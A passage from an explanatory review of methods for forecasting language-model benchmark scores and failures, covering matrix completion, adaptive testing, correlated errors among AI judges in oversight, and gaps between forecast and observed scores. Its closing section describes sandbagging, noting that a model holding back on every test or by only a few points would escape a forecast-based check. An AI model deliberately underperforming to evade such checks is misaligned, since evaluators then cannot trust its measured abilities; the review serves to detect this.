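The table of models and questions is also missing over half of its entries, mostly because 12 older models had no results on three of the benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average. For one of these older models, Yi-34B, the prediction from five similar models had an AUROC of 0.51, about what chance would give. For the six models with complete data, the AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.

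Those near-perfect figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The six models are three closely related pairs: two Claude models, two versions of GPT-5.4 and two of GPT-4o. The grading is also suspicious. It marked all four leading models as failing 356 of the 500 MMLU questions and 453 of the 500 short Python exercises in the benchmark MBPP. Yet Xiao and colleagues found that Llama3-70B, a much older model, answered 78% of MMLU correctly. If the test software wrongly fails every leading model on the same tasks, those failures are easy to predict from another model's results.

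Saban makes no claim about models much stronger than those in the pool, and notes earlier evidence that predictions based on similarity get worse for such models. The prediction test also used only single questions. In a separate analysis of 363 conversation tasks, all five models failed the 162 tasks in the largest group, most of which were at the greatest conversation length. This suggests that long conversations are a common weakness, but Saban did not test whether the groups predict a sixth model's failures.

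*CritICL* (2026), a method for improving a strong model's answers with examples of weaker models' mistakes, offers some evidence that weaknesses persist within a model family. When the results of several weak models were combined, the frequencies of different kinds of failure in weak and strong models had a rank correlation of 0.91 for the Qwen family and 0.88 for Llama. The exact frequencies changed with size, so a small model predicts the ranking of a larger model's mistakes better than their frequencies. Some mistakes may be common in all language models, in which case a small model from another family might predict them nearly as well.

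### Searching for failures

Another approach is to run the target on questions designed to find its weak points. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tree search that starts from benchmark questions. A language model writes new questions as the search proceeds. Some cover topics the search has not reached, while others slightly vary an earlier question to see whether the same error recurs. This model can search the web and run code to establish the correct answer. The system puts each new question to the target, grades the answer and uses the result to choose where to search next.

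It chooses which earlier question to build on with this score:

failures / tries + β × √(ln(parent's tries) / tries)

The first term favours questions whose variations have often led to failure. The second favours questions that the search has rarely used, and β sets its weight. If β is 0.5 and the parent has 20 tries, a question with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.87, while one with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 1.11. ProbeLLM would pick the second question because the search has tried it only twice.

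After the search, ProbeLLM groups the failures by the question and by a description of the error. A language model then summarizes each group using typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the target got right. This contrast helps it describe where the weakness ends. The search produced 19 groups for Llama-3.1-8B and 10 for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 4 for each model from failures on existing benchmarks. But for the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of the failures did not fit any group.

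ProbeLLM finds failures by running the target model at every step, so it can't identify them before the target has been tried. Llama-3.1-8B failed 86% of the questions derived from MMLU, but that figure doesn't predict how it would do on new questions, because the search is designed to move towards failures. ProbeLLM's summaries could become predictions if someone fixed them in advance, used them to mark new questions as likely failures and only then ran the target. Huang and colleagues did not include such a test among their main experiments, but they did show that training models on the failures reduced similar errors, so the failures were not all isolated.

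### Testing a written description

An earlier project, *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), tested whether written descriptions of models contain useful information about them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a model's answers on a topic, a few at a time, and summarized the model's strengths and weaknesses. A second model, Llama-3.1-405B, then received summaries of two models, along with both models' answers to three new questions, and had to match each set of answers to the right summary. Guessing would be right half the time.

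Yang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In one, the guesser saw a few sample answers from each model instead of a summary. The other used no description and matched the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score on the topic.

| Topic | Written summaries | Sample answers | Overall score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
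| High school chemistry | 71% | 59% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| High school world history | 62% | 61% | 61% |
| Machine learning | 66% | 63% | 65% |
| College mathematics | 71% | 64% | 68% |

Predictions based on the summaries were more accurate than guessing, but at most three points more accurate than predictions based on overall scores. Most of the summaries' benefit could therefore have come from showing which model was stronger. The comparison slightly disadvantages the summaries, because the method based on overall scores had information about which answers were correct, while the guesser using the summaries had to work that out.

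On questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals, sample answers worked much better than summaries (90% versus 74% in one case). Much of this advantage came from style, since some models use recognisable phrases. When Yang and colleagues removed the explanations and left only the chosen options, the summaries did best.

One of their examples comes close to a correct forecast. According to its summary, Llama-3-8B struggled with combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. On a new question, the model had to count the ways to choose three cards of different suits from a deck. It answered 1,716 instead of 8,788 because it left out the choice of suits. But this is a single example that the researchers picked, and the guesser in the main test always saw the answers, so it never had to predict which questions a model would fail.

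Newer work makes the descriptions more specific. *EvalTree* (2025) includes a method, TextDiff, in which a language model reads 50 tasks that the target failed and 50 that it handled well, then describes the skills the target lacks. The prompt for mathematics requires exactly 20 weaknesses and forbids details from the questions, so that each weakness could apply to new problems. *TIDE* (2026) uses nearly the same prompt.

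Such a list could be tested as a forecast. Before anyone runs the target on new tasks, a second language model would mark the tasks that depend on a listed weakness. Researchers would then check whether the target fails the marked tasks more often than the rest. They would also need to repeat the test with a list written for a different model. If that list predicted the target's failures equally well, the original list would only have identified tasks that are hard for language models in general.

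A useful forecast for agents would also separate harmless failures from damaging ones. The prediction test in *FailureScope*, the searches in *PROBELLM* and the matching test in *Report Cards* all used answers to questions, so none measured whether a predictor can tell these two kinds of failure apart in advance.

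## Which evaluations can predictions replace?

A prediction can replace a test when the result is unlikely to change what anyone does. Evaluators can therefore *triage*, running the tests whose results are uncertain or consequential and predicting the results of the rest. As a rough rule, a test is worth running if the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by the cost of the wrong decision, exceeds the cost of the test. Suppose an evaluation costs $500 and has a 1% chance of stopping a release that would cause $100,000 of damage. Skipping it saves $500 but costs $1,000 on average. If the damage would be only $10,000, skipping it is better.

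### Filling in a table of scores

Triage usually starts from a table of past results, with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty because nobody runs every system on every test. *Matrix completion* estimates the empty cells from patterns in the others. Here is a small example with one missing score:

| System | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
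| A | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 75 | ? |

B leads A by 10 points in mathematics, 15 in science and 20 in coding, so their scores are twice as far apart in coding as in mathematics. C also leads B by 10 points in mathematics and 15 in science. If the pattern holds, C should lead B by 20 points in coding, for a score of 70. A single factor can explain all the differences between these systems. A cruder method would add C's average lead of 12.5 points to B's coding score and predict 62.5.

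Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied this idea to a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They collected 2,604 public scores, which filled 23% of the cells. Their predictor, BenchPress, first converts each percentage *s* to log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90 to 95 counts as much as one from 50 to 68. After putting all benchmarks on a common scale, BenchPress calculates

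prediction = overall average + system offset + benchmark offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.

The offsets reflect how strong the system is and how high scores on the benchmark usually are. Each system has two factor values, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and each benchmark has two matching values, *v*₁ and *v*₂. BenchPress finds these factor values by adjusting the systems' values while holding the benchmarks' values fixed, then doing the reverse, until the formula fits the known scores. A penalty on large values keeps the formula from fitting noise. BenchPress then converts the predictions back to the original scale.

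Zeng and Papailiopoulos found two factors in the completed table. The main one was general ability, and all 133 benchmarks counted towards it in the same direction. The other separated benchmarks on long documents and coding from those on web research and competition mathematics.

They used two factors because that made hidden scores easiest to recover. In the largest blocks of the table with no missing scores, two factors also explained 91% to 98% of the variation between models. But these blocks are small. One has 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another has 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors are bound to explain much of the variation between them.

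Larger tables can need more than two factors. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) found that two components explained 90% of the variation across the 57 subjects of MMLU, but a mixture of 114 benchmarks needed eight. Smola also judged an earlier BenchPress table too sparse to estimate its correlations well. The public scores may therefore be too sparse to reveal more than two factors, even if the systems differ in more ways. Predictions based on those two factors would then miss a strength that shows up on only one or two benchmarks.

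### How close the predictions come

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of each model's scores and used BenchPress to predict them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 when predicting each benchmark's average. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's median error was 4.4 points. Its advantage was smaller on a table built from HELM, a public collection of evaluations, where its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 when predicting each benchmark's median score.

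A median error gives little information about large misses. BenchPress's intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time.

Predictions of a model's scores are more accurate when more of its other scores are known. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, using for each a table of only earlier releases and some of the model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, they counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 21 known scores, revealing ten automatically makes almost half of the errors zero. This affects Claude Sonnet 4.5 least because it had 79 known scores, and its error fell only from 9.1 points with one score revealed to 7.0 with five and 5.7 with ten.

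The same counting rule makes the paper's recommended set of five benchmarks look better than it is: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. Running these five reduced the median error over all scores to 3.9 points, and running a cheaper set reduced it to 4.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the sets using the same scores on which they measured the error, and they advise choosing again as the table changes.

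For many decisions, the order of the systems matters more than their exact scores. BenchPress ordered pairs of models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs without ties. The predictions identified only 72% of the models in the top tenth of a typical benchmark. A developer could use the predictions to discard clearly weaker versions of a model, but should run the benchmark to choose among the best.

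Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that prediction errors were larger when few models had taken the benchmark, when no other benchmark correlated closely with it, or when its scores varied widely. Errors were also larger when few of the target model's scores were known, when the table contained no similar model, or when the other models were much older. Removing all other models from the same company made no clear difference, so having models with a similar pattern of scores matters more than having models from the same company.

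BenchPress estimates the risk of each prediction from most of these warning signs and from how much several prediction methods disagree. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk, and 3.1 points for the lowest 60%. BenchPress recommends running the benchmark when the risk is high. Even when the risk is low, a real run can show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the questions before.

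### Real names and anonymous ones

A language model can also predict scores from the same table. For each hidden score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the target model's other known scores and the results of the five most similar models, including their scores on the benchmark being predicted. GPT-5.5 saw the real names of models and benchmarks in one version and labels such as "Benchmark A" in the other.

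| Predictor | Real names | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | No | 4.6 |

Without names, GPT-5.5 was no better than BenchPress. Adding names reduced its error by a quarter. Names mattered much more in Shan and colleagues' experiment, where Claude's estimates were nearly useless without the target's identity. Even without names, GPT-5.5 had the target's other scores, which contain most of the information a name provides.

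Some of the gain from names may again come from memory of published results. That part of the gain doesn't help with triage, because GPT-5.5 can only recall scores that somebody has already measured, and predicting those doesn't save any evaluations.

### Choosing what to run

Evaluators with a limited budget can first run the tests whose results are most uncertain. Zhao, Xu and colleagues tried this in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (2024), using 108 models that accept images and 176 datasets. They began with 20% of the scores, repeatedly added those with the most uncertain predictions, and predicted the rest. Prediction errors fell faster than when they added scores at random.

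But the most uncertain test isn't always the most useful one for predicting others. Smola gives the example of three nearly identical chemistry tests and one test unrelated to the rest. The unrelated test has the most uncertain result, but running it doesn't help predict the others, while running one chemistry test makes the other two results nearly certain. Across 11 tables of scores, choosing benchmarks that represent many others generally gave better predictions than choosing the most uncertain ones. An evaluator who wants a general picture should therefore start with representative tests. If the unrelated test's result matters, the evaluator still has to run it, because the other tests can't predict it.

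The same reasoning applies to single questions. In *adaptive testing*, the evaluator chooses each question based on the answers so far. Under the Rasch formula, the information from a question is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance of a correct answer. It is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.09 when *p* is 90%, so questions with uncertain outcomes are more informative, but they may also take more tokens. If the 50% question takes 5,000 tokens and the 90% question takes 500, the 90% question gives 0.18 units of information per thousand tokens, compared with 0.05 for the 50% question.

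Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) developed a fuller version of this method in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The questions differed greatly in cost. For GPT-4o, the average question about faulty tables cost 60 times as much as the average question about world religions.

Krumdick and colleagues' predictor gives each model a general ability and three narrower ones. At each step, it chooses the question that should most improve its predictions for the target tasks per expected token. They tested the predictions on 112 tasks from which the model being predicted had not answered any questions. The mean absolute error was below 7 points after 16 questions from other tasks, and below 6 after 128. Taking token use into account when choosing questions reduced the tokens needed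 to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing questions only because they used the fewest tokens did not work well.

The 112 tasks were new to the target, but the predictor had learned from 55 other models' answers to them, so the method doesn't show how a system will do on a test that no model has taken. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which usually write much longer answers. A preliminary analysis suggested that the method works for them too, but the token savings could be quite different.

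Adaptive testing also needs a difficulty value for every question. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) predicted this value from the question's text, and Ge and colleagues later did the same for coding tasks. The approach is *amortised* because one difficulty predictor is trained once and then reused for all later questions. On 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties worked about as well as measured ones.

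In simulations, adaptive testing measured ability as reliably as random selection with 53% fewer questions on average, and up to 86% fewer. These savings depend on having many questions to choose from. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, 31 questions were enough when the method could choose from 5,236, but not when the pool was much smaller. Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write new questions of a chosen difficulty.

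### What each prediction costs

A statistical model over past scores is usually the cheapest predictor, since fitting it once predicts every missing score in the table. A prompted language model is also cheap, but the user pays for every forecast. A short pilot run costs more and gives direct evidence about the target. At the prices Ge and colleagues report, each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs $0.70 to $1, so a pilot of 50 random tasks costs $35 to $50.

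| Predictor | What it needs | Added cost | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | Target's other scores | Fitting one table | 4.6 (median) |
| GPT-5.5 with names | The same, plus similar models' scores | A paid forecast for each score | 3.5 (median) |
| GPT-5 with a description | Written plan of the test | About one cent | 14.6 (mean) |
| Pilot of 50 tasks | Access to target and test | $35 to $50 | 4.5 (median) |

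These errors are only roughly comparable because the tests differ. The pilot's error is calculated for a system that solves half of the 500 tasks. The pilot's 90% interval is about 22 points wide, slightly narrower than BenchPress's. So a small pilot can be about as accurate as BenchPress, and it doesn't depend on the target resembling earlier systems. Predictions from other benchmarks save the most money when even 50 tasks are expensive or there are hundreds of benchmarks to cover.

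A language model's initial estimate can also replace a small amount of testing. Shan and colleagues found that Claude's estimates were as useful as four to eight graded answers. If that held for SWE-bench Verified, an estimate would save $3 to $8 in testing.

Evaluators can also combine a pilot with past scores. Zhao and colleagues found that matrix completion on past scores predicted accuracy with a root mean square error of 7.4 points, while a pilot on a random tenth of each dataset had an error of 15.2. Combining the two, with more weight on the pilot where matrix completion was uncertain, reduced the error to 6.9. Without the weighting, a plain average of the two had an error of 8.5, which was worse than matrix completion alone.

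### When skipping a test is risky

The forecast of 70 for system C in the small table above assumes that C's coding ability fits the same pattern as its other abilities. If C's developer had neglected coding, the forecast would be too high, and readers couldn't detect the mistake from the table. BenchPress has the same weakness with any system that has no close match among earlier ones.

New leading systems are often unusual in this way because they are stronger than everything in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that BenchPress is not designed to predict a stronger model from weaker ones alone. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models were harder to predict than new datasets. When they added seven newer models to their table and revealed 20% of those models' scores, basic matrix completion had an 8% larger error than a simple combination of averages. With half the scores revealed,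 its error was 15% smaller. A random pilot is therefore safer than a method that relies on how earlier systems behaved when the new system may be a large advance.

A new benchmark causes a similar problem because matrix completion can't estimate a column with no scores, so the evaluator needs a forecast from a description or a pilot. A few scores aren't enough either. In one experiment, BenchPress's 80% intervals were 32 points wide with five models' scores on a benchmark and 23 points wide with 20. Small samples can also make unrelated tests look alike. In the BenchPress table, GDPval, which covers professional work, and WideSearch, a web research test, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five leading models have scores on both.

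Contaminated scores can make predictions of other scores wrong. Suppose C's training data included the mathematics and science questions, and without them it would have scored 70 and 60, the same as B. The coding forecast should then be 50 instead of 70. Selective publication is harder to detect. If developers mostly publish their good results, predictions for the unpublished ones will be too high, and hiding published scores and predicting them can't reveal this bias. Evaluators can reduce contamination by replacing old questions, which Truong and colleagues suggest as a use for their question writer. They can also give more weight to scores from independent testers.

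Replacing safety tests with predictions requires the most caution. In the BenchPress table, a suite of safety tests was the hardest benchmark to predict from any other single benchmark. Its highest correlation with another benchmark was 0.62, compared with a median of 0.97 across benchmarks. Safety can also change between versions of the same model, so results from one version may not hold for the next. Truong and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's ability on AIR-Bench at 0.99 for the June 2023 version and 0.02 for the November version. These estimates imply that the chance of a safe answer to a question of difficulty 0 fell from 73% to about 50%.

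Predictions that are typically off by only a few points can also be too unreliable near a safety threshold. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a system scores above 50% on a test of dangerous abilities, and BenchPress predicts 40%. If the 90% interval is 27 points wide and errors follow a bell curve, the true score has about an 11% chance of being above 50%. Over 20 such predictions, the company should expect to miss about two systems that need the safeguards.

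Uncertainty estimates help evaluators see which predictions are too close to a threshold to rely on. But the estimates are based on past errors, so they can be too narrow for a system unlike those in the table. Evaluators can check for this by running a random sample of the tests they had planned to skip. If 10% of the predictions for those tests are badly wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are badly wrong, the chance is 18%.

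Spot checks can show that a prediction method has stopped working, but they will usually miss a rare dangerous result. When one missed result could do serious harm, the evaluator should run the test regardless of the forecast. The forecast can still be useful afterwards, because a measured score far below it may be a reason to investigate.

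## Can predictions help to oversee stronger models and find hidden ability?

Benchmarks come with correct answers that can be used to find a model's errors, but most real work does not. When a system writes more code or longer proofs than people can read, its supervisors can check only part of the output. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check, often because the system is more capable than the supervisor. Predicting errors could help supervisors focus their limited checks on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

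Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them contain errors, and reviewers have time to check 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 errors. If a predictor ranks the outputs by risk and its top 200 contain 60 of the errors, checking those 200 finds three times as many. If the predictor's scores for outputs with and without errors form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of about 0.81 is enough to do this. At 0.70, roughly the best that Pacchiardi and colleagues' assessors achieved within MMLU-Pro, the top 200 would contain about 42 errors.

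Now suppose the predictor would make half of the 100 errors too, so it ranks those outputs among the safest. If the 200 outputs it ranks riskiest still contain 60% of the other 50 errors, reviewers will find 30 errors. That is more than random checking would find, but none of them are shared errors, about ten of which random checking would have caught. Reviewers may not notice the problem. The unchecked outputs now contain 70 errors instead of 40, but a random sample of 50 of them would contain about four errors instead of two or three, and chance could easily produce that difference.

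### Errors that models share

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking wrong options at random would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or of similar size agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities.

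Part of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share a mistake. One wrong option may also be more plausible than the rest, which is still a problem for oversight because the model doing the checking may choose it too.

High accuracy makes it harder to measure how alike two models are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the formula

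similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With four options per question, chance agreement for these two models is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 87% of questions, their similarity is 0.057 / 0.187, or 0.30. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

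They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

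Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation).

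For these three judges it gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, so asking all three is only a little more informative than asking one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that nine judges amounted to two effective votes. Changing the type of judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

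A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether fixed claims were true. If the two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

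The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and only the second depends on how alike the models are. With probes that read each model's internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it didn't fall. Across individual pairs, that share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Someone choosing a checker would learn much more by measuring the pair's shared errors on a few hundred graded outputs than by looking at who made the models.

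Supervisors can find some shared errors without an answer key by asking models to judge both a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, both have made a mistake. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the contradictions reveal six shared errors. The other four stay hidden, because accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one is consistent. Six is therefore the minimum number of shared errors, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can raise this minimum without labels or further assumptions.

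### Accuracy against independence

One advantage of using weak models to check strong ones is that the two tend to make different mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of just 0.07. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time.

The formula for shared errors shows how these two facts weigh against each other. Take 1,000 decisions by a leading judge that is right 92% of the time, so 80 are wrong. A second judge makes the same decisions, and reviewers get a flag wherever the two disagree. Hossain and colleagues' averages imply roughly these results:

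| Second judge | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Correct decisions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 32 | 48 | 32 |
| Small open model | 44 | 36 | 304 |

The small model catches more errors but also raises 304 false alarms. Reviewers with time for 200 checks would find about 25 errors by sampling its flags. With the leading model's flags, they could check all 64, spend the remaining checks on random unflagged decisions, and find about 39 errors. Even if they had time to check all of the small model's flags, they would find slightly more errors by using the leading model. Independent errors are useful, but here they don't make up for the small model's poor accuracy.

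The false alarms arise because a checker that relies on its own answers will dispute a correct answer whenever its own is wrong. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect in judges, which underestimated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves. Gorbett and colleagues' results also favour more accurate checkers. Replacing the models' written verdicts with probes cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts, so the drop came from the probes' greater accuracy.

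A mixed panel can still be useful where the leading models are not much better than the small ones. On a set of safety judgements, a majority vote of three leading models was 68% accurate, while a panel of six leading and five small models reached 71%. On the first set of answers, where the leading models were far ahead, the three alone did better (93% against 92%).

### Weaker models as predictors

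A checker can estimate the risk that an answer is wrong without solving the problem, by learning from graded answers what mistakes look like. Few studies have directly tested whether a weaker model can predict a stronger model's mistakes this way, and most let the predictor see the finished answer. That is fair for oversight, since the answer already exists and the supervisor only has to decide whether to check it.

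The closest test is *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on graded answers from seven more capable systems, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The model predicted which of 1,953 new answers from the same systems were correct with an AUROC of 0.863. Combining the systems' own stated confidence with the length of their answers gave 0.649. A language model that judged the answers without special training scored 0.532, barely better than chance, so the small predictor's skill came from its training on graded answers.

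Some of that skill is less useful than it appears. Hayes and colleagues pooled seven systems and 20 benchmarks in their test and gave the predictor the names of both. Without the names, its AUROC was 0.813. On 397 questions that some systems got right and others got wrong, the predictor still tended to rank the correct answers higher. The difficulty of the question can't explain this, but knowing which systems are generally stronger could explain part of it. The predictor also kept most of its accuracy when it saw the answer without the question, so it does seem to pick up something from the answers themselves.

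A predictor trained only on answers from the four strongest systems had an average AUROC of 0.649 on eleven models it had not seen. Adding answers from three weaker systems raised this to 0.814. The strongest systems probably made too few mistakes for the predictor to learn from, as with the assessors for o1. But several of the eleven models were small, such as Mistral-7B, so the result is weak evidence about a future system stronger than all seven in the training data.

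Similarly, the shared predictor that Xiao and colleagues built from Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of answers from Gemma3-27B, a model more than three times its size, with an AUROC of 0.865. But Gemma was one of the eight models in its training data, so this also wasn't a test on an unfamiliar stronger model.

Without any graded answers, a supervisor can measure how improbable one model's output is according to a second model. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had the second model assign a probability to each token of the first model's answer in turn. Their measure, *perplexity*, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If an answer has four tokens and the second model gives each a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. If it gives one of them 0.01 instead, as can happen with a wrong date, the perplexity rises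 to 3.4.

On MMLU, high perplexity identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. In the comparisons that Gorbett and Jana highlight, the second model was always more accurate, so those comparisons don't show that a weak model can check a strong one this way. Still, the AUROC on MMLU was unrelated to the accuracy gap between the two models, which is mildly encouraging.

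Another reason for hope is that checking a solution may be easier than finding one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. Their verdicts agreed with human experts' verdicts more often than their steps were correct. That standard is easy to meet, because a checker that approved every step would agree with the experts exactly as often as the steps were correct. The models were also checking their own work, not a stronger model's.

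Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to notice. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how well 15 models could check the solutions of 15 others. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to reject. When strong models were wrong, they had usually made an early mistake and then built a well-organised solution that was consistent with it. Checkers accepted these wrong solutions more often. A predictor that has learned to recognise the errors of today's models may therefore miss more of the errors that future models make.

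### When a score falls short of its forecast

Predictions can also help when the answers are known but the score looks too low. The prompts, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do are called *elicitation*, and poor elicitation gives a score below the model's real ability. A forecast based on the model's other results provides something to compare the score with. The size of the shortfall means little until it is divided by the forecast's usual error:

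gap = (predicted score − observed score) / typical prediction error.

Suppose a model scores 55% where the forecast was 70%. If the forecast came from matrix completion with BenchPress, which is typically off by 4.6 points, the 15-point shortfall is 3.3 times the typical error. If it came from GPT-5 reading a description of the test, with a typical error of 14.6 points, the shortfall is about equal to the typical error and so is unremarkable.

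Large gaps between forecast and score will sometimes occur by chance. BenchPress's 90% intervals extend roughly 2.9 times its typical error on each side of the forecast. If its misses are symmetrical, about one forecast in 20 will be too high by more than that even when nothing is wrong with the test, so screening 100 scores should produce about five false alarms.

The forecast should also come from outside the model. Barkan and colleagues found that models tend to overestimate their own success, so comparing a model's results with its own predictions would make almost any model seem to be underperforming.

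A large gap doesn't reveal its cause, but each of the likely causes suggests a different check:

| Possible cause | What to try | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting fault | Regrade the saved answers by hand | The score rises without a new run |
| Poor prompt | Rerun with other prompts or tools | The score rises with some of them |
| Sandbagging | Train the model on some correct answers | The score rises sharply after little training |
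| Real weakness | All of the above | The score stays low |

The third check is the hardest to interpret, because training can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it could already do, and can raise the score of a model that was never holding back. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, training models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on correct answers raised their average score on 15 language tasks by 11.2 points, from 75.1%. Training them instead on answers from much smaller models that had been trained on the task added 7.4 points. A weak supervisor can therefore raise a stronger model's score considerably. The gain was larger when the two models made different mistakes.

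### The case of Apertus-70B

Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a gap in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a study of school mathematics. They wrote 100 templates for word problems in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each by changing details such as names and numbers. They then fitted a statistical model to the results of dozens of language models, using features such as model size and the amount of web text in each language. To test it, they left out one language at a time and predicted every model's score in that language, with an average error of 5.98 points.

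Apertus-70B, an open model, scored 23% on the English problems, while its size and the features of English predicted 75%. The 52-point gap is 8.7 times the typical error of 5.98 points. Sampling error is only about 2.3 points for a single score, so it can't explain the gap.

Enevoldsen and colleagues describe the result as an idiosyncrasy of this model in this language, and they don't diagnose it further. In their tests, Apertus-70B averaged 58.5% on the same problems in the other 14 languages, so it can do much of the mathematics. Too little English in training is an unlikely explanation, because English makes up about 40% of the text in the model's main training stage. A general weakness in mathematics would not make English its worst language, and the forecast already took account of the model's results in other languages. *Apertus* (2025), the developers' own report, does describe the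 models as comparatively weak in mathematics and says they had not yet had the kind of reinforcement learning that usually improves it.

The smaller Apertus-8B also did worse in English (25%) than in the other languages (31% on average), which makes chance an even less likely explanation. Every model outside the Apertus family did better in English, so the cause is probably something the two Apertus models share, either in their training or in how they respond to the English prompt.

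A formatting fault could explain the gap. Models had to put the final number inside a special box notation, and the grader marked any response without a readable answer as wrong. If Apertus-70B could really solve 75% of the English problems, about 70% of its responses would have to be unreadable to bring the score down to 23%. Enevoldsen and colleagues released the responses, so anyone could check this by counting the unreadable ones. Until someone does, the gap is evidence that something unusual happened, but not that the test missed an ability.

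Other gaps in the same study look more like real weaknesses. Several large models scored well below their forecasts in Estonian. Olmo-3.1-32B, for instance, scored 19% in Estonian and 96% in English. About 90% of the Olmo models' training text is English, so poor Estonian would not be surprising.

### Deliberately low scores

Sandbagging would produce the same kind of gap as a bad prompt. A forecast is most likely to expose it when a model underperforms on only one kind of test, because its scores on the others keep the forecast high. If the model held back on every test, the forecast would fall along with the scores and the gap would disappear. Small reductions are also hard to detect. A model that deliberately scored five points lower would have a gap of about 1.1 against a BenchPress forecast, which is well within normal error.

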